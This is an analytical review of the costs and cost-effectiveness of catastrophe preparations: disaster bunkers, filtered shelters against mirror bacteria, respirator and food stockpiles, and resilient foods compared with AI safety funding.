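Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) endorsed an earlier version of this analysis. It found that the world already had a fairly high level of shelter, and that more shelters seemed fairly likely to help only against an engineered pandemic, for which it saw better responses. This is weak corroboration, because the review relied on research that Open Philanthropy had paid Beckstead to do.

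Beckstead also answered Jebari's argument from unforeseen hazards, reasoning that if refuges are unsuited to nearly every catastrophe on the list, they are probably unsuited to most of those missing from it. This is a reasonable default, but it depends on the list being a fair sample of possible catastrophes, and people more easily imagine disasters that resemble ones they already know.

### Evidence from COVID-19

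The pandemic that began in 2020 was a partial test of whether a population can isolate itself. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) examines China and Western Australia, which both kept the virus from spreading widely for most of two years. By 18 January 2022, official deaths per 100,000 people were 0.39 in China and 0.34 in Western Australia, compared with 255 in the United States. Some observers doubted China's count, but an independent model also gave a figure below one per 100,000.

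The pandemic began in China, which has the world's longest land border, and Western Australia is a state with about 2.7 million people. Neither is a bunker or an island nation. Both kept trading, and Western Australia's economy grew in 2019–20 on iron ore exports. Baum and Adams call such places open refuges, as opposed to closed refuges, which allow no contact with the outside.

The success did not last. The more contagious Omicron variant was already spreading in Western Australia when the state reopened its border in March 2022. By then, vaccination had made isolation less valuable. In China, a strict lockdown in Shanghai that spring caused food shortages, and the government abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December. Baum and Adams concluded that an open refuge may not be viable against such a contagious virus.

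A deadlier disease would give people more reason to accept strict isolation, but it could also disable the staff who enforce that isolation. COVID-19 killed about 2% of confirmed cases and never threatened civilisation, so it is weak evidence about a pathogen designed to kill everyone. Both places also started isolating only after the outbreak began, so they provide little evidence about whether people would live in a sealed refuge for years before an outbreak.

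This evidence makes isolation look more feasible and purpose-built bunkers less necessary. If a whole country can close itself off in time, recovery will not depend on 100 people in a bunker. Helping a remote island plan its border closure, quarantine and food supply might then be a better use of money than building a bunker, at least against pandemics that give some warning.

### The price of a permanent bunker

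A bunker that has to work without warning needs people living in it already. Jebari wanted continuous occupation because anyone who arrived after a pandemic began might carry the disease inside. If 100 occupants each receive $50,000 a year, their pay comes to $5 million a year, or $100 million over two decades, before the cost of food, medical staff, maintenance, drills and quarantine for each new group.

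Recruiting people to live in refuges may be difficult at any price. In August 2022, about 25 people interested in shelters spent a weekend near Oxford examining the idea. In *Biodefense Shelters*, Vaniver recalls asking who would live in a shelter or move their family into one, and says nobody raised a hand.

Vaniver came to think that shelters were of low value, largely because the world already has isolated communities. Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific grows its own food and once went 18 years without outside contact. The first such community provides most of the benefit. A new refuge might still speed up recovery by thousands of years if its occupants could read our records and knew how to check whether the outside world was safe.

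Vaniver liked only one proposal, an island farm under strict quarantine, worked by young people doing national service. Using national service would solve much of the staffing problem, because conscripts already expect to spend a year or two away from home. The main difficulty would be finding a manager who took the quarantine seriously, year after year, when nothing was happening.

Another participant, Korhonen (2022), was more negative, concluding in *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* that a shelter that reliably protects even a small group from an otherwise fatal catastrophe is probably infeasible. Korhonen also thought that shelters for the rich and powerful would probably raise the overall risk, because they would have less incentive to prevent disasters they expected to escape. This second objection is weaker for a refuge whose occupants are chosen by lot.

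Ulrik Horn, who has worked on shelter design since about 2022, estimated from comparable projects that an elaborate bunker would cost $200 million to $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. Vasco Grilo, who writes about the cost-effectiveness of reducing catastrophic risks, used this range to estimate what such a bunker would achieve.

Grilo began with the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.01% chance of biological extinction by 2100, which implies about 0.0027% for 2031 to 2050. He assumed the bunker would halve this risk, a reduction of about 13 in a million. The bunker would cost $398 million, or about $30 million for each one-in-a-million reduction.

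He considers this result far too favourable. He thinks the superforecasters overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of a million, so he suspects they overestimated the biological risk too. But if Snyder-Beattie's estimate of at least 1% is right, the bunker would look about a hundred times better than in Grilo's calculation.

The $398 million estimate may be too favourable for another reason. It is near the bottom of Horn's range because Grilo averaged the protection bought per dollar, which suits a funder who spends a fixed sum. But a funder who commits to finishing one bunker also has to pay for any overruns. On the same assumptions about the spread of costs, that funder would pay about $10 billion on average, or about $750 million for a one-in-a-million cut in risk. The funder could do better by abandoning the project as soon as costs began to escalate.

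Assuming that a refuge would halve the risk is also generous. The estimate starts from the chance of extinction, not the chance of catastrophe, so it already assumes that everyone outside dies. To halve that risk, the occupants would have to survive half of the disasters that killed everyone else and then rebuild, and no one has tested a bunker for either.

### Cheaper shelters for a newer threat

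In late 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. If anyone made them, they might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and persist in the environment. Distance might protect isolated peoples much less than it would in an ordinary pandemic. That possibility weakens one of Beckstead's main reasons for thinking refuges are redundant.

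The warning also lends some support to Jebari, because Beckstead's list, a decade earlier, did not include this hazard. But it does not show that Jebari's general-purpose bunker was the right answer. The shelters proposed since then are specialised, and most of the spending on them could wait until the threat appeared.

In *Last Line of Defense*, Horn describes a plastic tent inside an existing building, such as a garage or warehouse. Fans push air through several filters in a row and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside. Horn estimates that materials and supplies for six people would cost $46,400.

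| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Filters and ducts | $3,900 |
| Tent | $10,300 |
| Water treatment | $4,000 |
| Waste system | $2,000 |
| Power | $12,000 |
| Food for one year | $7,200 |
| Protective suit and decontamination equipment | $7,000 |

That is about $7,700 per person. Horn rounds this up to $10,000, which gives the headline figure of $1 million for 100 people. Jebari's refuge would cost over a thousand times as much per person.

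The headline figure covers little beyond the equipment and a year of food. It leaves out:

- labour, design and company overheads
- the surrounding building and a well
- furniture and medical care
- replacement filters, spare parts and routine upkeep
- training, drills and the staff to run them
- food after the first year

It also assumes six people per tent. Horn planned to sell the first model, including its filters, water and waste systems, for $39,000. *Last Line of Defense* describes that model as suitable for up to four people. Adding the other items from the table brings the price to about $15,700 per person, excluding the building, upkeep and staff.

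The largest uncertainty is how much protection people would need. Horn wanted no more than a 1% chance that a single microbe would get in over a year, even with outdoor air as contaminated as in the worst recorded dust storms, which means letting through at most one particle in 100 trillion. Filters in series at a former plutonium facility let through an average of one in a trillion, so Horn's design extrapolates beyond the best evidence. *Surviving mirror life*, a manual for adapting ordinary buildings, specifies 99.999% filtration, which lets through one particle in 100,000. These requirements for the same hazard differ by a factor of a billion, and estimates of the price per person won't be very informative until someone narrows that gap.

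Clean air would also not restore farming. One commenter on Horn's proposal argued that the main danger of mirror bacteria is the damage they could do to the biosphere and the food supply, and a tent offers no protection against that. Horn presents the shelters as one part of a larger response, meant to keep people alive while others find a way to live outside again.

Horn expects such a catastrophe to unfold slowly enough that governments could prepare for production in advance and build the shelters only when they needed them. For example, sheltering a million people at $10,000 each would cost $10 billion, but governments would pay this only if the threat appeared. At an illustrative probability of 0.1%, the expected cost is $10 million, plus the cost of keeping designs, suppliers and trained people ready. This is far cheaper than a standing bunker, but it works only if the warning comes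 early and factories, transport and electricity keep running long enough to build the shelters.

Practical progress has been modest. Horn scheduled a first unit for early 2025 to test whether it could hold a stable pressure while people used it. By 2026 some biosecurity specialists had turned to instructions for converting a bedroom into a clean room with household materials. In rough trials, tape and towels had reduced the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold, but the goal was a thousandfold. *Surviving mirror life* assumes at least two weeks' warning and calls for many more field tests before anyone relies on its methods.

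Horn believes that most effort should for now go into preventing mirror bacteria from being made. If a funder has already set aside money for shelters, trials look like the best next use of it. Having people live in a few units, at $39,000 each, for several months would show whether the design works before anyone plans to build thousands.

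## Costing stockpiles of protective equipment and food

A filtered shelter protects people only while they stay inside, and some have to leave to keep power, water and food supplies running. Protective equipment for those workers costs far less per person than any refuge, but it must still be usable when it is needed, which may be many years after purchase.

### Price, shelf life and storage

The yearly cost of keeping one person's equipment in stock is roughly

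P / L + s

where P is the purchase price, L is the shelf life in years and s is the yearly cost of storage and management. Not every item will protect someone in an emergency. If u is the chance that an item is in date, reaches the right person, fits and gets proper use, the cost per person protected is (P / L + s) / u. Delivery costs extra, but only if the emergency happens.

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie used elastomeric respirators as an example. These are reusable masks made of a flexible material such as silicone, with replaceable filters. He was fairly confident of getting the price down to $10, and current testing suggests a shelf life of 20 years, so P / L would be 50 cents per person per year.

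Storage could nearly double the annual cost of Snyder-Beattie's respirator, bringing it closer to $1. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) models the cost of supplying health workers in a severe pandemic. In its model, health workers need 10,612 elastomeric respirators for every million people in the population. Those respirators cost about $5,000 a year to warehouse and manage, or 47 cents each.

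Reusable elastomeric respirators still cost less than N95s, the standard disposable type. In the same model, a stockpile needs 6.1 million N95s per million people, at a total cost of $512,000 to $1 million a year, compared with $74,000 to $127,000 for the elastomeric stock.

### Whole populations and essential workers

The United States has about 340 million people. Buying each of them a $10 respirator would cost $3.4 billion, or $170 million a year over 20 years. Snyder-Beattie compares this with the roughly $10 billion a year the country spends on missile defence.

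Covering only essential workers is much cheaper, but estimates of their number vary threefold. In the RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) use a figure of 16 million. Snyder-Beattie suggested a stock of 30 million. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million.

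| People covered | At $10 each | At $25 each | At $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | $160 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| 30 million | $300 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| 50 million | $500 million | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 340 million | $3.4 billion | $8.5 billion | $17 billion |

Elastomeric respirators typically sell for well above the target price. The Federation of American Scientists gives a typical range of $20 to $40, and Snyder-Beattie's interviewer had paid about $50, although Snyder-Beattie's team says some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5. Patel and colleagues assume a price of $25 if the government spreads its order over several years, and $50 if it wants everything within one year, which would force manufacturers to expand quickly. Snyder-Beattie hopes to lower the cost by using food-grade silicone, fitting one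 filter instead of two, and making many more masks. These changes sound feasible, but someone would have to check that the cheaper mask still seals and lasts.

The shelf life is just as uncertain. Patel and colleagues give two to five years for filters and five to ten for facepieces. A $25 respirator that a government replaces entirely every five years costs $5 a year, ten times the target. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost at about $3 a year, but a $30 respirator kept for ten years costs that much without any replacement filters. If tests showed that filters last ten years instead of five, governments would save as much on filters as they would if the price halved, and the tests would probably cost far less than redesigning the mask.

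### The four-part plan

Snyder-Beattie's team drew up a four-part plan against the worst biological catastrophes. The first part is respirators, and the second is making buildings safe enough for people to take their respirators off, eat and sleep. The third is a detection system that raises the alarm before an outbreak has spread widely. These three parts are meant to gain time for the fourth, medical countermeasures such as vaccines, which would eventually have to end the emergency.

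The team thought the first three parts might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. That includes up to $500 million for 30 million respirators in the United States, $5 million to $10 million a year for tested instructions on protecting buildings, and up to about $100 million a year for detection.

The plan favours barriers because a good filter stops particles of any origin, so it works without anyone knowing which pathogen is involved. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, so anyone who stockpiles vaccines has to guess correctly which disease will strike. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, which would not protect anyone against an unrelated disease. Snyder-Beattie concentrates on the lungs because they are the most exposed route into the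 body, and because people can improvise eye protection far more easily than a respirator.

Snyder-Beattie also prefers simple technology, since a country would need enormous quantities within weeks. Some is already in use for other purposes, such as triethylene glycol in natural gas processing. Its vapour kills airborne microbes and appears safe to breathe, and the United States produces enough to treat the air in all its industrial buildings continuously. Studies in the 1940s found that the vapour reduced airborne microbes about 10,000-fold, but Snyder-Beattie expects only about a thirtyfold reduction in a normally ventilated building. Using industrial supplies would avoid the cost of a separate stockpile, but as of the interview nobody had worked out how to redirect them in an emergency.

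### RAND's costing of physical defences

In *RAND Health Quarterly*, Patel and colleagues summarise a more detailed analysis of similar measures. They assume a near-worst-case outbreak and a near-best-case response, in which the government acts at once and the public complies. They calculate how well the equipment would have to perform to keep at least half of vital workers fit for work, a threshold they call arbitrary. They then describe one way of achieving that performance and estimate its price. Because the method leaves out human failure, its cost estimates are closer to a minimum than a forecast.

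For a fast-spreading outbreak, they recommend a respirator for each of the 16 million workers and air cleaning in every vital workplace. They calculate that the two measures must together provide a protection factor of 100,000 per hour. Respirators that filter both incoming and outgoing breath 200-fold provide a factor of 40,000, and cleaning the equivalent of all the air in the room 2.5 times an hour provides the rest. If each worker occupies 100 square metres under a three-metre ceiling, this takes about 10 million portable air cleaners. At $50 to $100 each, the cleaners cost $500 million to $1 billion, and the respirators add $400 million to $800 million. These figures exclude storage and replacement.

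Cheaper respirators could require expensive additional measures. Snyder-Beattie says his preferred respirator has a protection factor of about 100 in each direction. To reach RAND's target with it, workplaces would also need ten air changes an hour and four times as many cleaners, which would add $1.5 billion to $3 billion. He believes that 10,000-fold protection from the respirators alone would be enough. If he is right, RAND's target is stricter than necessary.

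In an outbreak that spreads unnoticed, the same equipment is useful only if someone raises the alarm in time. Patel and colleagues propose two systems that read all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for known diseases. One would analyse nasal swabs from 10,000 people a day for about $129 million a year, and the other aircraft wastewater from ten major airports for about $131 million a year. Within seven years the two would cost as much as the most expensive version of the respirators and air cleaners.

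These detection budgets need checking before anyone adopts them. The study's summary recommends reading 16 million genetic fragments a day from the swabs, but the number needed in its detailed calculation is about 515 million, and the price is based on the larger number. For wastewater, the summary gives 145 billion fragments a day and the calculation gives about 90 billion.

For a pathogen that persists in the environment, Patel and colleagues consider filtered safe zones and sealed suits. In one design, people work in respirators inside a sealed warehouse or gymnasium, and eat and sleep in pressurised tents like Horn's set up inside it. Households would get simpler kits. Patel and colleagues do not estimate the national cost of these measures. They recommend building prototypes first and have no estimate of how well the suits perform in practice.

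RAND's broad agreement with Snyder-Beattie is not independent confirmation. Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, helped fund the study, though RAND says donors have no influence on its findings. Ulrik Horn, the shelter designer, co-wrote the study. RAND also describes the recommendations as a first attempt that needs more detailed work before anyone acts on them.

Suppose the United States nevertheless buys the respirators and air cleaners at the lower price of $900 million and replaces everything every five years, spending $3.6 billion over 20 years. Grilo's bunker, which halves the risk of biological extinction for $398 million, would reduce that risk more per dollar even if the equipment eliminated it. But if the bunker costs $10 billion, as it might for a funder committed to finishing it, the equipment is better value as long as it cuts the risk by more than 18%.

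Unlike a bunker, the equipment could also justify its cost in a less extreme pandemic. At $11.8 million per statistical life, $3.6 billion is worth spending if it saves about 305 American lives in expectation. The Federation of American Scientists cites a chance of at least 4% to 11% of a pandemic in the next 20 years. At 4%, the equipment would have to save about 7,600 people in that pandemic, which seems modest for a country that lost over a million people to COVID-19. A government could therefore justify the purchase without settling how likely extinction is.

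### Storing food

Workers need food as well as respirators. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) considers disasters that block sunlight for years, such as a nuclear winter. It rejects storing five to ten years of food for everyone because this would be very expensive, would take too long to help in a near-term catastrophe, and would leave millions more people malnourished if governments built up the stocks quickly.

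If a basic ration is 220 kilograms of grain a year and grain costs $300 a tonne, feeding one person for a year costs $66, and feeding 8.2 billion people costs about $540 billion. A five-year stockpile would therefore cost roughly $2.7 trillion and a ten-year stockpile $5.4 trillion, excluding silos, transport and spoilage.

Five years of rations would weigh about nine billion tonnes, or roughly three years of the world's cereal harvests. Filling the stores within a decade would take about 30% of every harvest. Storing 10% of each harvest instead would take 30 years and have much the same effect as a 10% shortfall. Denkenberger and colleagues note that the world could technically cope with such a shortfall by wasting less food and using less for animals and fuel, but that prices might rise beyond what poor people can pay.

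Preventing extinction requires much less food than preventing famine. The world already stores about half a year's supply, which could feed a tenth of the population for five years. This is consistent with an estimate the paper cites that about 90% of the people who survived a nuclear war would die if the sun were blocked for that long, assuming continued trade but no aid, migration or further conflict. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, far more than recovery is likely to require. The greater extinction risk is the one Beckstead raised, that fighting or equal sharing would use up the food and leave nobody with enough. Extra storage therefore helps most where a group of survivors can keep control of it.

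A year's grain reserve for 30 million essential workers is affordable. It would weigh 6.6 million tonnes, cost about $2 billion on the same assumptions, and take about 0.2% of one harvest. More convenient food would cost $36 billion, at the $1,200 per person that Horn allows for a year's food in a shelter.

Countries could also add to their reserves without storing years of food. Some biosecurity specialists want industrial countries to expand their food stocks by at least a quarter. For a country that holds half a year's supply, that means another six and a half weeks of food, which would cost about $8 per person in grain. The extra weeks would give the government time to introduce rationing, divert animal feed to people and start producing resilient foods. If the government regularly sells the oldest grain and buys new, the main running cost is storage.

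### Purchases and grants by late 2026

Most of the traceable public money has gone to conventional equipment. In 2024 Reuters reported that the US government had granted up to $510 million to restock the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, with domestically made items such as isolation gowns. At RAND's bulk price, 16 million elastomeric respirators would have cost $110 million less than that maximum.

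In 2022 the stockpile held about 540 million N95s, which would give 50 million essential workers one a day for just under 11 days. A pilot purchase of elastomeric respirators for it began in 2021, but Patel and colleagues knew of no large stock of ones that also filter exhaled breath.

Philanthropists have begun to fund efforts to stockpile respirators. Founders Pledge granted $539,800 to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security to persuade Congress to stockpile better respirators. If the campaign raised the chance of a $400 million purchase by one percentage point, expected spending would rise by $4 million, more than seven times the grant. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has supported ProEquip, which is working on a respirator stockpile for critical infrastructure workers.

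Much of the groundwork for costing stockpiles was unfinished in mid-2026. The National Academies' *Committee on Personal Protective Equipment for Workplace Safety and Health Agenda* (2026), for a meeting that June, lists a respirator standard for the general public as still in progress and schedules ProEquip and state officials to advise on what guidance stockpile managers need. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) concluded that existing stockpiles and factories probably could not equip all vital workers. Detection has had some government backing, including a system Britain announced in January 2025 to sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections.

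### Whether the equipment would work on the day

The most familiar objection to stockpiling is that supplies expire. A manager at the manufacturer 3M told a National Academies workshop that the US stockpile held out-of-date products when demand soared in 2020. Snyder-Beattie made a similar point in his interview but later corrected himself, saying the main problem was that the stockpile held too few masks. An expired respirator may still filter well, but *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and colleagues, 2024) points out that it no longer counts as approved by the US agency that certifies respirators. Many states have thrown away masks they bought in 2020. Buying a fifth of the stock each year would keep it from all expiring at once, and regular orders would also keep factories open.

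Fit is a smaller problem for elastomeric respirators than for N95s. Snyder-Beattie says his preferred model fits about 90% of faces on the first try, though beards break the seal. Some workers cannot wear one because of religious norms or assistive devices, and would need powered respirators, which cost much more. Moisture also collects inside the mask, which is uncomfortable, and speech is harder to understand.

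Training could take longer than delivery. In three Canadian hospitals, teaching staff to use and clean elastomeric respirators added 10 to 15 minutes to each fitting session. For 16 million workers, that is 2.7 million to 4 million extra hours. Patel and colleagues suggest buying enough equipment to test everyone's fit within a week. If sessions were one-to-one, the extra minutes alone would occupy at least 67,000 trainers for that week. American employers must also normally arrange medical evaluations before handing out respirators. The Federation of American Scientists wants regulators to announce in advance when they would waive such rules.

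Distribution is the hardest part to guarantee. Snyder-Beattie imagines a respirator arriving on every essential worker's doorstep, but the drivers would need protection before they could make deliveries. States normally have to request supplies from the federal stockpile, and they then decide who gets them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping respirators in workplaces instead, where each takes up about as much space as a large coffee mug. It also proposes letting employers pay manufacturers for the right to buy respirators later. This would avoid storage costs but leave workers unprotected until production starts.

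These problems compound. If 90% of respirators are in date, 80% reach their users, 90% fit and 70% are used properly, u is only 45%. At $1 a year per respirator, protection still costs only about $2.20 a year per protected worker, but the programme misses RAND's goal of keeping half the workforce safe. If delivery instead succeeds or fails for the whole country at once, there is an 80% chance that 57% of workers are protected and a 20% chance that none are. Storing the respirators at workplaces removes most of the risk of a nationwide delivery failure. RAND proposes a trial that would equip some military bases and compare their rates of ordinary respiratory infections with those of unequipped bases. This could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Failure in the trial would rule the system out for anything worse, but success against seasonal viruses would not prove that it could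 stop a far more contagious one.

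## Costing food production and rebuilding after a catastrophe

If farming failed for years, stored grain would run out and survivors would have to produce resilient foods. Preparing to make these foods costs far less than filling silos, because a funder pays in advance only for plans, research and pilot plants.

Denkenberger and colleagues list many ways to produce food with little or no sunlight. Some use existing plant matter: mushrooms grow on wood, cattle can digest plant fibre, and factories can turn that fibre into sugar. Bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen need no sunlight. Seaweed and simple greenhouses in the tropics would still yield food in weak light. Together, these sources could supply several times the calories everyone needs.

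The worst cases considered are catastrophes that block the sun. Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war could block it for five to ten years, and a supervolcano or a large asteroid could also devastate farming. The milder cases are sudden losses of about 10% of world food output, for example from a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents at once.

Resilient foods can't save people killed directly by a blast or a pathogen. Most of these foods also need working factories, electricity and transport. They are therefore mainly a defence against habitat risks, in which people survive the initial disaster but can't farm afterwards.

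### How the 2022 model works

Denkenberger and colleagues compared resilient foods with research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well as people. They chose AGI safety because people who work on existential risk tended to rank it first.

They measured benefits as a share of humanity's long-term potential. That potential falls if humanity dies out or never rebuilds, but also if a catastrophe leaves survivors under a global dictatorship or with permanently worse values. Because the measure counts these other outcomes, it makes any given catastrophe look worse than a measure of extinction alone would.

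The calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each uncertain input from a range of plausible values, works out the cost-effectiveness, and repeats this up to 32,000 times to produce a spread of estimates.

For the first of the two versions, Denkenberger set most of the inputs and took the rest from a survey by ALLFED, a non-profit that works on resilient foods. ALLFED sent the survey to 32 researchers on global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight also co-wrote the paper, and four had ties to ALLFED. Anders Sandberg, another co-author, set all the inputs for the second version himself. The table gives the average values.

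| Input | Survey version | Sandberg version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of plans, research and pilots | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the work stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost in a full-scale nuclear war | 42% | 7% |
| Potential lost in a 10% shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of the war loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 20% |
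| Share of the shortfall loss that preparation prevents | 30% | 30% |

The chance of war in the survey version covers only a war that Russia or the United States starts in the false belief that it is under attack. Denkenberger and colleagues lowered an earlier estimate, which averaged about 2% a year, to 0.8% because no such war had happened in 47 years. They lowered it further for each future year, assuming that the peace would hold.

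Multiplying the averages shows roughly how the model works. In Sandberg's version, 75 years at 0.5% a year, a 7% loss and a 20% reduction save about 0.5% of humanity's potential. At a cost of $40 million, that is roughly $8,000 per millionth of the potential. Grilo's bunker costs $30 million for a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk, thousands of times as much.

Much of that gap comes from the assumption that nuclear war would destroy 7% of humanity's potential. A funder who cares only about extinction and permanent collapse might put the loss at 0.01%. The price would then rise 700-fold to about $5 million, still lower than the bunker's.

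### The comparison with AI safety

For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues adapted an unpublished model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project. Their average estimate of the expected loss from AGI is about 5% of humanity's potential. They assume that about 500 safety researchers will be working when AGI arrives, and that doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and adds 2.3 people to the eventual total. With these averages, each recruit protects about one part in 100,000 of humanity's potential, at a cost of roughly $600,000 per millionth.

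Denkenberger and colleagues assume that funding for food has the same logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt suggested for research funding. They estimate that the field had received less than $1 million when they wrote. In the survey version, the next dollar is worth about 20 times as much as the average dollar of a $100 million programme, and the programme's last dollar is worth about a fifth of the average.

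The table shows how many times more cost-effective resilient foods are than AI safety, and the modeled probability that they are more cost-effective at all.

| Money for resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar in 2022 | 400 times (98%) | 100 times (99%) |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 times (92%) | 10 times (97%) |
| The last dollar of the programme | 6 times (84%) | 3 times (93%) |

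The preprint reports these numbers inconsistently. Its abstract gives 86% and 95% for the last dollar, but its results table gives 84% and 93%. Denkenberger and colleagues use the lower pair in the abstract of the accepted manuscript. For Sandberg's last dollar, the preprint's text gives a ratio of 3, but the table gives 4.

The percentages are the share of simulated runs in which food spending does more good per dollar than AI safety spending, so they depend on the model and its input ranges being right. Denkenberger and colleagues still consider them more robust than the ratios, which extreme runs can distort. Using Sandberg's average inputs, the average food dollar does about 75 times as much good as an AI safety dollar, compared with 10 times in the simulation. A likely reason is that the AI safety field is tiny in a few runs, which makes each extra researcher look enormously valuable.

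### What drives the result

Food is the better buy in both versions, but for different reasons. In the survey version, 10% food shortfalls account for about as much of the benefit as full-scale nuclear war, and the result is most sensitive to how much long-term harm such a shortfall does. In Sandberg's version, shortfalls contribute about a hundredth as much as nuclear war, and the result is most sensitive to the yearly chance of nuclear war.

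Sandberg's version is more useful to a funder who wants to reduce the risk of extinction. Losing a tenth of the world's food would leave nearly everyone alive, and the survey's estimate of a 13% loss of long-term potential depends on the shortfall leading to something much worse, such as a nuclear war.

To test the result's robustness, Denkenberger and colleagues set inputs to their most pessimistic plausible values until AI safety was more cost-effective than the next dollar spent on food. This took three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. The test does little to detect errors in the model's structure or inputs whose whole range is too optimistic.

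There is some reason to doubt this optimism. All four authors worked on resilient foods, though two had also published on AI safety. Half the survey's respondents had ties to the organisation whose work they were assessing. The survey also asked what percentage of the harm resilient foods would prevent, which presumes they would prevent some. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge all this and say uncertainty about the far future greatly reduces their confidence in the result.

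Three reviewers later assessed the paper for the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. The most critical reviewer wrote that spending $86 million to prevent about 40% of the harm of a full-scale nuclear war seemed absurd on its face. The same reviewer objected that the paper did not use discounting and said Sandberg's version was in effect a survey of one person. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs. They agreed that the cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

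A higher cost reduces the value of the last dollar proportionally much more than the value of the next one. Suppose the same benefit takes $1 billion instead of $100 million. In the survey version, the last dollar would go from 6 times as good as AI safety to about 0.4 times, while the next dollar would go from 400 times to about 270, because under logarithmic returns the early money still produces much of the benefit.

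That makes the logarithmic assumption crucial, but the same reviewer doubted it. If a resilient food is useless until it is fully developed, early spending achieves nothing by itself. Denkenberger and colleagues replied that cheap early research had already helped identify the most promising foods. Some early steps could also help on their own, such as making sure national leaders know these foods exist.

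The value of further spending also depends on how much has already been spent. Companies have developed mushrooms and gas-fed bacteria for commercial reasons, and the paper acknowledges that tens of millions of dollars of this work may be relevant. If $20 million of the $100 million has already been spent, the next dollar does about 60 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety, rather than 400 times.

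### Why the comparison has dated

The paper cites GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as a sign that AI was becoming more general. It estimates spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year and assesses AI risk over the next 100 years. AI has since advanced very quickly, and spending on AI safety has grown well beyond that figure.

Earlier AGI would shorten the useful life of resilient foods because, as Denkenberger and colleagues point out, it might destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a failed harvest. If the preparations stay useful for only five years, every ratio in the survey version falls to a quarter of its value, and the last dollar does only 1.5 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety. Sandberg's ratios fall to a fifteenth of their value. In his version, the last dollar then does a fifth as much good as a dollar for AI safety, though the next dollar still does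 nearly seven times as much.

A larger AI safety field has the opposite effect. With 2,000 researchers instead of 500, each new one adds a quarter as much, so every food ratio is four times higher. A higher estimate of AI risk, however, would lower the ratios. The old comparison is therefore not enough to decide how to divide money between the two causes now. Its figure for the next dollar is also out of date, because ALLFED has kept working since.

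There is a case for funding resilient foods even if AI safety is a better use of money. The paper cites an earlier estimate of $0.20 to $400 per life saved, counting only people now alive and only 10% food shortfalls, compared with $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes assessed by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, most of that range remains competitive, and aid agencies could fund the work without taking any view on extinction.

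### Whether a food plan encourages war

A backup food supply could create a moral hazard, because governments that feared nuclear winter less might keep larger arsenals or be more willing to fight.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the moral hazard of resilient foods from the end of the Cold War. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said studies of nuclear winter were one reason for cutting his country's arsenal. Those studies had raised the expected death toll from hundreds of millions to billions, which the team treated as a 1,000% rise. During the Cold War, arsenals changed by about 20%. The warheads given up would probably have hit less populated places, so the potential damage fell by perhaps 10%. Dividing 10% by 1,000% gives an elasticity of 0.01, from which the team inferred that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of resilient foods.

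The survey version raises the average to 4% to allow for uncertainty. Sandberg's version lowers the average to 0.4%, partly because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

The 1% figure is flawed because a rise can be 1,000% but a fall can't exceed 100%. If governments instead respond equally to equal ratios, a food plan that prevents 30% of the harm would lose about 4% of its benefit, which happens to match the survey version.

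A bigger weakness is that the estimate comes from one episode and measures the size of arsenals, not the chance of war. But the effect would have to be large to reverse the conclusion. A plan that prevents 30% of the harm from a nuclear war does more good than harm unless it makes such a war at least 43% more likely.

### What small groups of survivors could use

Recovery requires more than feeding survivors. Baum (2018) observes that research on global catastrophes often neglects resilience, probably because the field focuses mostly on prevention and few of its scholars have a background in resilience research.

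Maher and Baum's *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe* (2013) was an early attempt to fill this gap. They point out that survivors may live in small, isolated communities with no access to world trade, so each would have to survive and rebuild by itself. They propose listing the environmental and social stresses a community would face and identifying which ones it couldn't cope with. If dust blocked the sun, for example, the main environmental stress would be lack of food, and the social stresses would include the breakdown of institutions and the loss of knowledge.

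Maher and Baum use this approach to suggest putting food stores near likely survivors, for example in the equatorial Andes, and building libraries or schools that could withstand a catastrophe. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

Hanson's preference for hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers as refuge occupants complicates plans for refuge libraries. A modern factory needs thousands of specialists and suppliers. A group of 100 people may have only 50 or 60 working adults, most of them busy finding food, so an electrical engineer would have little to work with. At first, the most useful skills would be those a household can practise on its own, such as growing crops, preserving food, making tools and delivering babies. Metalworking and medicine beyond first aid would become more useful as the population grew and some people could specialise.

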